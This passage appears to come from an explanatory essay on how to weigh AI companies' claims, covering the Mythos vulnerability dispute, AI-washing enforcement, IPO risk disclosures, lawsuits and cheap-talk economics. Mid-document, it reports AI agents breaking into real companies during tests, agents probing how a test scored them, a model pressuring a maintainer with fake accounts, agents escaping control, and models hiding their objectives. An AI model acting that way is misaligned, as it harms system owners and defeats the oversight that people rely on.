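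Critics objected mainly to what Anthropic had left out. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, noted that the company gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing security tools. A false positive is a reported flaw that does not exist, and developers can waste days on one. In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, Ottenheimer added that the 244-page technical document published with the model gave no count of the flaws the model had found.

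Khlaaf's complaint was fair, although Anthropic had said it found no false positives among the flaws in one much-tested video program, where an automatic tool could confirm each one. Anthropic later published more figures, which Ottenheimer lists. Mythos had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. People had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 90.6%, or nearly 1,600, were real, so about one in ten was a false alarm. Most of the 23,019 reported flaws were still unchecked, so Ottenheimer was right to separate them from the confirmed ones.

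Altman also criticized Anthropic, telling a podcast that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few people. He compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell a shelter for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he gained if customers believed him, and he offered no evidence about the model itself.

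### Could cheaper models do the same?

Keeping Mythos secret would protect nobody if a cheap public model could do what it did. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested this for AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws. Fort isolated the small pieces of code containing two flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave each piece, with some background, to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight found the simpler flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully worked out the subtler flaw, in OpenBSD.

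A reader then asked how the models would do on the FreeBSD code after its developers had repaired it. Fort ran six of them three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code, five of which contain a flaw. A model that catches all five but also flags two-thirds of the sound pieces would produce more than 6,600 false alarms, and fewer than one report in a thousand would be real. That two-thirds rate comes from a single piece of code, so the real rate could be very different, but finding a flaw is clearly easier when someone has already pointed to the right place.

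Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder version of the test. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, as Anthropic had done with Mythos. None correctly identified either flaw in eight attempts per file, although some came close. They did much better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant part of the file. In tests by the security company Vidoc, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed it every time, The Decoder reported.

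The critics' best case was curl, a program that transfers data and runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had expected a long list of flaws, but in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) he reported only one, of low severity, and concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. Other AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, which may have left little to find. Mythos still missed some flaws, since AISLE later found six more in the version that Stenberg's team had corrected.

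Mozilla had the opposite experience with Firefox, and rated Mythos as capable as elite human researchers. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) brings this conflicting evidence together. Across 21 large organisations, 262% more serious flaws were recorded in May than the 2025 average. Mythos may not explain the whole increase, because Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching than usual, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI therefore could not say how much better Mythos was than older models at finding flaws.

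Its conclusion about exploits was much firmer. On an index combining about fifteen tests, Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use, was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at scores from an early, weaker version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

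Much of the dispute therefore came from people discussing different skills. Fort's experiment and the curl scan mainly tested whether models could find flaws, and neither had a model build a working attack. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) said that Anthropic had been most worried about the model's skill at building exploits. Anthropic caused some of the confusion, because its April announcement had emphasized the thousands of flaws just as much.

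### The rest of 2026

In July, Mythos Preview and one human researcher found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours, cost about $100,000 and effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

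HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Because they had an incentive to defend their work, their withdrawal is better evidence of Mythos's abilities than any claim Anthropic could make about its own model. It shows that Mythos could make discoveries that experts had missed, but not how dangerous the model would be if criminals used it, since nobody was using HAWK yet and breaking a mathematical design is different from attacking a company.

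AI models did break into real companies' systems that summer, while their developers were testing them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scoring them. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), concluded that the models had ignored signs that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

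Meta and Google had similar incidents, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026). In a test by AISI, Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, sent harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran the project. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking for the test and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

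These incidents weaken the claim that the danger was only marketing, because the models got into systems whose owners had not consented. They also show that Anthropic's April plan addressed only part of the problem. Restricting access protects the public from criminals who might use a model, but not from a model that misbehaves while its developer is testing it. Four companies had such incidents, so the danger was not unique to the model Anthropic had singled out.

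Criminals were also using AI more. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers used cheap open models or bought access to other models illegally. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen.

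The rise in attacks fits Anthropic's April warning that the period before defenders caught up could be "tumultuous". Their lack of novelty does not fit the more dramatic fear that attackers would discover unknown flaws in every major system. However, this was not a fair test of that fear, because Anthropic had kept Mythos from the general public and its partners had spent months repairing their software. The report gives some support to Fort's earlier argument that cheap models already mattered.

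Keeping a model secret probably delays others from matching it for less time than it once did. AISI found that open models matched the best closed models on its hacking exercises after four or five months, down from six to ten in 2025. It warned that this shorter lag might not hold after a jump as large as the one Mythos made.

### Was GPT-2 a good reason to doubt Mythos?

Mythos was easy to compare with GPT-2 because a company had again called its own model too dangerous to release, and because Dario Amodei had helped write the GPT-2 announcement before he founded Anthropic. Altman published his remark about "a misplaced worry" 19 days after the Mythos announcement. Within days, a BBC article, which appeared in translation as Ratopati's *AI Companies Accused of Profiting from Fear of Technology*, used GPT-2 to cast doubt on Anthropic's claims. It also suggested that Anthropic might simply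 lack the computing power to offer Mythos to everyone, and the company did not answer that question.

One earlier case is weak evidence, however. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often such warnings are right and considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If r of n earlier warnings were right, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next one is right as

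(r + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

With no earlier cases, the estimated chance that a new warning is right is 1/2. Counting GPT-2 as one failed warning lowers it to 1/3, which justifies doubting the new warning but not dismissing it. If AISI then published test results that were ten times more likely with a correct warning than with a wrong one, the chance would rise to 83%, compared with 91% without counting GPT-2. The factor of ten is invented, but even moderately good evidence about the new model soon outweighs a single old case.

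OpenAI's claim that releasing GPT-2 might do serious harm was the one that failed. Its claim that the model could write convincing text was correct. This was the only precedent before Mythos, so the history gave people a slight reason to believe Anthropic about what its model could do. Critics who used it to suggest that Mythos was ordinary drew the wrong lesson. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, for example, Newport thought early tests suggested that Mythos might be little more than an older model tuned for a few benchmarks. Epoch AI's later review contradicts that view.

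The GPT-2 case is more relevant to the claim about risk. In 2019 the harm depended on whether propagandists would bother to use the model, and OpenAI guessed wrong. Anthropic also had to guess how many attackers would use Mythos, how skilled they would be, and how quickly developers would fix their software. Its evidence was much more direct, because a working exploit is most of an attack, whereas a convincing fake article does harm only if people read it and change their minds. But the public release of GPT-5.5, a somewhat weaker model, had caused no catastrophe by June, which is a reason to think Anthropic may have overestimated the damage.

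Nobody can tell from what happened after April whether Anthropic was right about the danger, because it did not release the model. No harm would have followed either way, whether because the restrictions prevented it or because the model was not dangerous. People can say that OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 was misplaced only because OpenAI eventually released that model in full.

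## Are claims more reliable when the law can punish the speaker?

Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it on arrival. If a false message can bring punishment, fewer people should send one, and listeners have more reason to believe what they hear. The founder who lies to investors about her X-ray program could lose her money and go to prison, whereas if OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 in 2019, it would have suffered some embarrassment but probably no fine or lawsuit.

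Suppose 100 start-ups sell automatic shopping apps, and the 50 whose apps work all say that they work. If 40 of the other 50 make the same claim, an investor who hears it should put the chance that it is true at 50 out of 90, or 56%. If fear of prosecution cuts the number of false claims from 40 to 5, the chance rises to 50 out of 55, or 91%.

The threat has to be large enough to deter lying, though. Someone who gains G from a lie and has a probability q of paying a penalty F profits on average if G is greater than q × F. If the authorities catch one liar in twenty, the penalty must be more than $20 million to deter a lie worth $1 million.

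### False claims about using AI

AI washing means exaggerating to investors or customers how much a product or business uses AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American share markets, brought its first well-known cases in March 2024 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. According to *The First Real Test*, an analysis by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Delphia claimed to use AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found these statements false and misleading. The two companies agreed to pay a combined $400,000, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

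The case against Albert Saniger involves far more money. His start-up, Nate, sold an app that was supposed to buy things from online shops without human help. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that he raised over $42 million by misleading investors about the company's AI. Quinn Emanuel reports that he claimed a success rate of 93 to 97%, but that the government alleges contractors placed the orders by hand. The Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged in Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that the true rate of automation was "effectively zero percent" and that he told employees to keep it secret. According to Holland & Knight's (2025) summary of the SEC's allegations, he also had engineers stand by during demonstrations to complete the test purchases. Prosecutors charged him with two crimes that each carry up to 20 years in prison.

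Saniger had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so he may have believed his own promises at first. If the allegations are true, his hype became a lie when he learned the real figure and kept quoting a different one.

In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, settled a case against Air AI. The agency had accused the company of taking millions of dollars from small businesses with deceptive claims about growth, earnings and refunds. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the operators will pay $50,000 because they and the company could not pay the judgment, CFO Dive reports.

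Sources disagree about how active the authorities now are. Fleischaker (2026), writing on Holland & Knight's blog in August, found that enforcement against misleading AI claims "has not softened". But in July 2025 the White House had told the FTC to make sure its investigations did not "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) calls this a continued decline but tells clients that lower numbers do not mean lower risk. Law firms have a reason to say this, because they sell advice on avoiding such cases. The SEC's head of enforcement gave their view some independent support in October, when he told Reuters that his staff were examining what AI companies disclose.

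The early fines look too small to deter anyone. If the AI label brings in 15% more funding, the low end of HEC Paris's estimate, a company that would otherwise raise $10 million gains $1.5 million. That is nearly four times the combined fines of Delphia and Global Predictions. A founder who expected only a fine of that size would gain by lying even if she were certain to be caught. The prospect of prison makes lying less attractive, but the authorities have to prove that she knew her claim was false.

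Claims about the present are easier to check. An investigator can look at Nate's records and count how many purchases the software completed. Opinions about the future are much safer for the speaker. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in a company's share-offering documents is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. Anthropic could therefore tell investors in October 2026 that it believes AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" with little risk of being sued if the transformation is slow. Most of the hype in earlier sections was about what AI would soon do.

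### Anthropic's share prospectus

Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that investors receive when a company first sells shares to the public, the website The State of AI argued that the filing would test the company's warnings. The site wrote that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years, but that officers and directors would now have to sign a statement of the risks.

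*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28%, in the IPO filing Anthropic made on 26 October. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had 38 pages out of more than 250, or at most 15%. Anthropic's list covers losing key staff and running short of computing power as well as rogue AI, so its length is weak evidence of how worried the company is. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

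The most quoted passage in Anthropic's SEC filing begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns are that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Read literally, this is a claim about what people have said, and it would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were one in three or one in a billion.

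Amodei had been much more definite in 2025, putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. His colleague Hubinger had put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who takes the danger seriously, reads the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot".

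The mild wording is weak evidence about what Anthropic's leaders believe, because lawyers had good reasons to keep it vague even if every director privately agreed with Hubinger. A company has no agreed probability of human extinction, and printing one might frighten off buyers without giving any extra protection against a lawsuit. The wording therefore does little to support a sceptic's view that the leaders exaggerate when they are free to and grow cautious when a false statement could bring legal penalties.

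Other passages are more informative because they describe the present. Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them. It also said its most capable models had shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure whether they behave as intended. Customers and regulators can read the filing too, and competitors can quote it to them.

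The law encourages this kind of admission. Facebook once warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Shareholders sued, alleging that the company already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court let that claim go ahead in 2023, and Facebook failed to get the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. Since then, a company takes a serious risk if it tells investors only that its safeguards "may" fail when they already have.

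### Why warning investors can be cheap

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the offering documents misstated or left out an important fact. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares may also have to pay, unless they can show that they investigated carefully.

These rules punish companies for hiding dangers, but rarely for exaggerating them. If a company warns of a disaster that never happens, people who bought its shares anyway have nothing to sue about. So companies have a strong reason to list every danger they can think of. Suppose 10% of companies have a problem that will ruin their investors. If all of them warn of it, and so do 95% of the sound companies, a warning should raise an investor's estimate of the chance of ruin from 10% to only 10 ÷ (10 + 85.5), or about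 10.5%.

The SEC's rules do little to help investors tell these companies apart. They discourage generic warnings and require a short summary when the risk section is longer than 15 pages, but a company does not have to rank its risks or estimate how likely they are.

Warnings can also protect a company's more hopeful statements. Since 1995, a federal law has shielded companies from many private lawsuits over failed forecasts if the companies labelled the forecasts as such and added "meaningful cautionary statements". Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection, so Anthropic could not rely on it in October.

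An older, judge-made doctrine does cover such offerings. In a 1993 case, investors had bought bonds to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The casino's backers said in the prospectus that they believed it would earn enough to pay the debt, and it did not. A federal appeals court rejected the investors' suit because the prospectus had also warned in detail that this might happen. So a company going public can still reduce the legal risk of optimistic statements by including specific warnings with them, and once its shares are trading, the 1995 law covers its later forecasts too.

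*Promising pessimism* (2011), by the sociologist Richard Tutton, examines this mixture of hope and gloom in the biotechnology industry. Other researchers had concentrated on the industry's promises, but Tutton studied the "futures to be avoided", such as drugs that fail, that companies describe in documents for investors. A company can tell the press about cures and the regulator about possible failure without contradicting itself, because the warnings help to protect it if the cures do not arrive.

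The comparison with Anthropic holds only partly, because a biotechnology company that warns its drug may not work lowers expectations of the drug, while a warning that AI could endanger humanity implies that the product is extremely powerful. Ortutay suggests that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point".

Investors learn something from risk sections in general. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it in their annual reports, and that share prices reflected what they wrote. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared each company's reports with its own earlier ones. Most companies repeated their earlier wording, and the shares of those that changed it did worse over the following months. Changes to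 the risk section were especially informative about later returns.

A first prospectus has no earlier version to compare it with, so investors may learn more from Anthropic's next few annual reports than they did from the 93 pages. For instance, Anthropic might remove a sentence about safeguards, or report that something it said "may" happen has happened.

### Warnings quoted in court

In its IPO filing, Anthropic listed its own warnings about AI among the dangers to its business, saying they "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

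On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair business practices, and much of their case rests on statements by the companies' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman on the end of the world, Amodei's one-in-four estimate and Musk on "civilization destruction". It also quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

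If the plaintiffs won, the warnings would have helped to shut down the companies' main line of work, which would hurt them far more than any fine for AI washing. But no court has ruled on the case, and suing is much easier than winning. It is also unclear how much of the legal risk comes from the warnings. The plaintiffs sued Meta too, although the remark they quote from Zuckerberg is much milder and lists misuse and loss of human control among "many important concerns" about superhuman AI. They also rely on break-ins by AI agents, which would have given them a case even if the companies had never warned anyone.

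California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A company that has described a danger for years will struggle to persuade a court that the danger was unexpected.

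The statements he calls misleading, however, are OpenAI's reassurances. He alleges that the company told the public it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments, when it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had disclosed only 27 incidents publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. That would total $400,000 if the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but could reach billions if it counted one for each misled user.

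Calling for a slowdown brought a separate legal risk. Within ten days of Amodei's September essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

These suits make it harder to dismiss executives' warnings as free advertising. They may also make future warnings rarer, because a cautious lawyer could now advise an AI company to say less in public about dangers it takes seriously. Outsiders would then find it harder to learn what worries its staff.

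### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A model could cause such an incident by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

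Unlike the rules on share offerings, SB 53 could also punish a false alarm. If Anthropic had known that Mythos was an ordinary model and announced that it was too dangerous to release, it might have broken the law. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Hubinger's 10% would be hard to prove insincere, and it would be hard to call unreasonable because many researchers give similar figures.

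The fine is also small for companies of this size. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The law also does not apply to campaigners, journalists or politicians, who can exaggerate or dismiss the danger freely.

SB 53 will probably matter most for claims about danger that can be checked against records, as Nate's claims about automation could be. If a developer reported that its model had failed a test of bioweapons knowledge, but its own logs showed that the model had passed, the developer would have trouble defending the report as an honest opinion.

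## How should a listener weigh a claim from someone who profits from it?

Few of the claims people hear about AI fall under SB 53 or the securities laws, so listeners usually have to decide for themselves how much to discount a claim. Under Bayes's rule, a result in probability theory, a listener who hears a warning should ask how likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. The warning should change the listener's mind a lot if the speaker would warn far more often about real dangers than imaginary ones, and little if the speaker would warn about equally often in both cases.

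### An expert, a consultant and a campaigner

Suppose 10 of every 100 new AI models are dangerous. A disinterested expert warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, so for every 100 models she gives 9 correct warnings and 9 false alarms. Half of her warnings are right, so a warning from her should raise a listener's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 50%.

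If 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, a consultant who sells protection against dangerous models might warn about 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the safe ones. That makes 9 correct warnings and 54 false alarms, so his warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 14% (9 in 63). A warning from a campaigner who warns about every model leaves that chance at 10%.

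The campaigner's warning is no evidence either way about the model's safety, so a listener who thinks "she would say that anyway" should go back to 10%, not down to zero. A warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker warned more often about safe models than about dangerous ones. This could happen if, for instance, a company talked freely about imaginary dangers and hid the real ones, but the company's interest in being noticed is not enough reason to suspect it of this.

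The same calculation works for any starting estimate if the listener uses odds:

odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not).

A chance of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The expert's warning multiplies the odds by 9, the consultant's by 1.5 and the campaigner's by 1. If the consultant does not warn, the chance of danger falls to 1 in 37, because he stays silent on only 1 of the 10 dangerous models but on 36 of the 90 safe ones.

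| Chance of danger at the start | After the expert warns | After the consultant warns | After the consultant does not warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 20% |

Two careful listeners can therefore agree about a speaker's motives and still disagree about the danger, because they started with different estimates of it. Much of the disagreement about AI and extinction probably comes from this difference, and exposing someone's financial interests will not settle it.

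The rate at which an interested speaker would raise a false alarm, the consultant's 60%, is the hard number to find in real life. A speaker's past record helps only with claims of the same kind. By Todd's count, company leaders' forecasts of AI progress were only slightly too early, but a listener can't infer from that how often the same leaders would call a harmless model dangerous.

### What a biased speaker can still convey

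The consultant's habits were fixed, but real speakers choose their words knowing that listeners will discount them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what a biased speaker can convey through cheap talk alone.

The founder with the X-ray program illustrates their model. Let θ be the share of a hospital's X-rays that her program can safely read alone, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Only the founder knows θ. The hospital wants to hand over exactly θ of its X-rays. The founder earns a fee for each one, so she wants it to hand over a little more, θ + b, where b is her bias. She does not want more than that, because too many missed tumours would ruin her. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share the hospital hands over and the share that side wants.

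Suppose b is 0.1. If the hospital believed every figure she gave, she would add 0.1 to the truth. The hospital would learn to subtract 0.1, she would start adding 0.2, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. She can still get a rougher message across, by saying only whether θ is "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some cut-off a. On hearing "low", the hospital's best choice is the middle of the lower range, a/2. On hearing "high", it is the middle of the upper range, (a + 1)/2. For the founder to use the words honestly, she must have no preference between them when θ is exactly a. What she wants at that point, a + b, must therefore lie halfway between the hospital's two responses:

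a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (a + 1)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the hospital hands over 15% of its X-rays if the founder says "low" and 65% if she says "high". If the program can really read 20%, she wants the hospital to hand over 30%. She tells the truth and says "low", because 65% is further above 30% than 15% is below it.

With a bias of 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero, so the founder would say "high" whatever the truth was and the hospital would learn nothing. A smaller bias allows finer distinctions.

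| Founder's bias | Most detailed set of ranges she can credibly convey |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | None |
| 0.1 | Below 0.3; above 0.3 |
| 0.05 | Below 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; above 0.47 |
| 0.025 | Below 0.1; 0.1 to 0.3; 0.3 to 0.6; above 0.6 |

Each range is 4b wider than the one below it, so a biased speaker is more precise about a low figure than about a high one. A founder with a bias of 0.025 can tell the hospital that her program reads less than a tenth of its X-rays, but the most she can say for an excellent program is that it reads more than six tenths.

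*Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) extends the model to conversations that other people overhear. In one of its examples, a witness would increase a bias of 0.08 to about 0.086, just enough to reduce the number of ranges from three to two. AI executives rarely speak to only one audience, since investors also listen to what they tell senators.

These ranges are the most a speaker can convey, and she may convey less. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, point out that there is always another stable outcome, in which listeners ignore everything and speakers therefore have no reason to say anything meaningful. People who dismiss every claim from an AI company could help to bring this about. (The mathematics is sound, although Kono and Kandori (2021) had to repair a mistake in the original proof.)

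The founder is honest about a weak program only because she does not want the hospital to rely on it too much. Many speakers have no such reason to avoid exaggerating. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) considers two hostile sides who can send each other free messages. Each side wants the other to cooperate, whatever its own intentions, so every kind of sender prefers the same message and the message is uninformative. Start-ups raising money are probably closer to this case than to the hospital example, because a founder with a bad product wants investment at least as much as a founder with a good one. The same paper finds that even a very small cost can make messages partly informative, provided it weighs more heavily on one kind of sender than on another.

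### Why exaggeration becomes normal

In Sobel and Crawford's model, nobody is fooled on average, because every listener understands the speaker's incentives. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) instead assumes that some listeners take every statement literally, while the rest know how much speakers exaggerate and correct for it. The main example is a stock analyst addressing a whole market, and founders talking to investors are in a similar position.

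Suppose a founder expects her company to earn $10 million next year and wants investors, on average, to act as if the figure were $12 million. Her bias b is then $2 million. If a share α of the investors are credulous, she will announce

true figure + b/α.

If 20% of investors are credulous, she announces $20 million. The informed investors know that founders in her position add $10 million, so they subtract that and get the true figure, $10 million. The credulous investors believe the announced $20 million. The average belief is then 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = $12 million, which is the average she wanted.

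If only 5% of the investors were credulous, she would have to announce $50 million to get the same average. Exaggeration therefore grows as the audience becomes more sophisticated, and it misleads the few who still believe it by more. Teaching investors to be sceptical protects those who learn, but it may expose everyone else to greater exaggeration.

The same discounting misleads investors about founders who don't exaggerate. Suppose another founder also expects $10 million and says so. Informed investors who take her for an ordinary founder will subtract the usual $10 million and conclude that she expects to earn nothing. To lead them to the right estimate, she would have to claim falsely that she expects $20 million. Some of the AI specialists who told Galanos that they exaggerated a little to win funding may have been in her position.

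Because audiences discount claims they expect to be exaggerated, it is hard to get AI researchers to speak more plainly. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* urges researchers and developers, especially those at powerful companies, to choose precise technical descriptions even when these are less appealing. If everyone did so at once, audiences would stop discounting claims. Anyone who does it alone will sound unambitious unless listeners can tell that she isn't exaggerating as others do. One way to show this is to replace adjectives with details. An investor knows roughly how much to discount "revolutionary", but has less to discount in "it found 94 of the 100 tumours in a public set of test images".

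In a model by Kartik and colleagues, speakers exaggerate even when no listener is credulous, provided that lying has a downside for them, whether fines, the effort of faking evidence or a bad conscience. In their worked example, this downside is k times the square of the exaggeration, which always stays below b/k. Doubling k therefore halves that limit. This is a reason to have legal penalties even when they are too small to make everyone honest.

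*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) found that when claims have an upper limit, speakers exaggerate nearly all the time, and some of them cluster at the highest claims, where listeners can't tell them apart. For warnings about AI, the upper limit is human extinction. If people with moderate and severe worries both say that AI "could kill everyone", the audience can't tell who is more worried. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within ten years is more useful because it leaves room for someone to be more alarmed, though a listener still has to guess whether he inflated it.

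All this assumes that informed listeners know how large the bias is. If they overestimate it, they can end up further from the truth than listeners who simply believe the claim. For example, most of the forecasts in Todd's 2025 article turned out to be too low, so readers who dismissed it as company hype were correcting for an exaggeration that was not there.

### Claims against interest

An interested speaker can be more informative than a neutral one when she speaks against her own interest. Suppose half of all X-ray programs are good. A neutral reviewer judges nine out of ten programs correctly, so when he advises a hospital not to buy one, the chance that it is bad rises from 50% to 90%. A saleswoman advises against her own program 1% of the time when it is good and 20% of the time when it is bad. If she tells the hospital not to buy, the chance that the program is bad rises to about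 95%. Her usual advice to buy raises the chance that the program is good only from 50% to 55%.

*The Value of Biased Information* (1985), by the political scientist Randall Calvert, showed that a rational decision-maker can do best by seeking advice from people who share her leanings. A minister inclined to fund an AI project might consult an enthusiast, because an enthusiast's "no" would be a strong reason to stop. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy and argued that leaders whom voters hold responsible for mistakes have particular reason to value such a warning. The method fails if the minister treats the enthusiast's expected "yes" as further support.

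Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for the danger he described looks like a claim against interest, as does the HAWK designers' decision to withdraw their own scheme. But admissions can also be strategic. Speakers who notice that audiences trust admissions can confess to something minor so that people believe their larger claims, so it matters how much an admission hurts the speaker.

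Listeners often can't tell whether a speaker gains or loses by making a claim. An AI company that calls its own model dangerous may gain investors or lose customers. Suppose a listener thinks the two are equally likely. If the company gains from warnings, it behaves like the consultant and warns about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. If it loses from them, it warns about only 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If the listener first puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%, a warning would raise it to 14% if the company gains from warnings and to 47% if it loses from them.

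If a listener doesn't know whether a company gains or loses by warning, a warning raises the chance that the model is dangerous to just 18%, because the average warning rates are 65% for dangerous models and 32.5% for safe ones, a ratio of 2. This is well below the midpoint of about 30% between the figures for the two kinds of company. Companies that gain from warnings give most of them, so a warning is itself a sign that the company gains. It would therefore help this listener a lot to find out which companies really lose by warning.

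### Many speakers with the same interest

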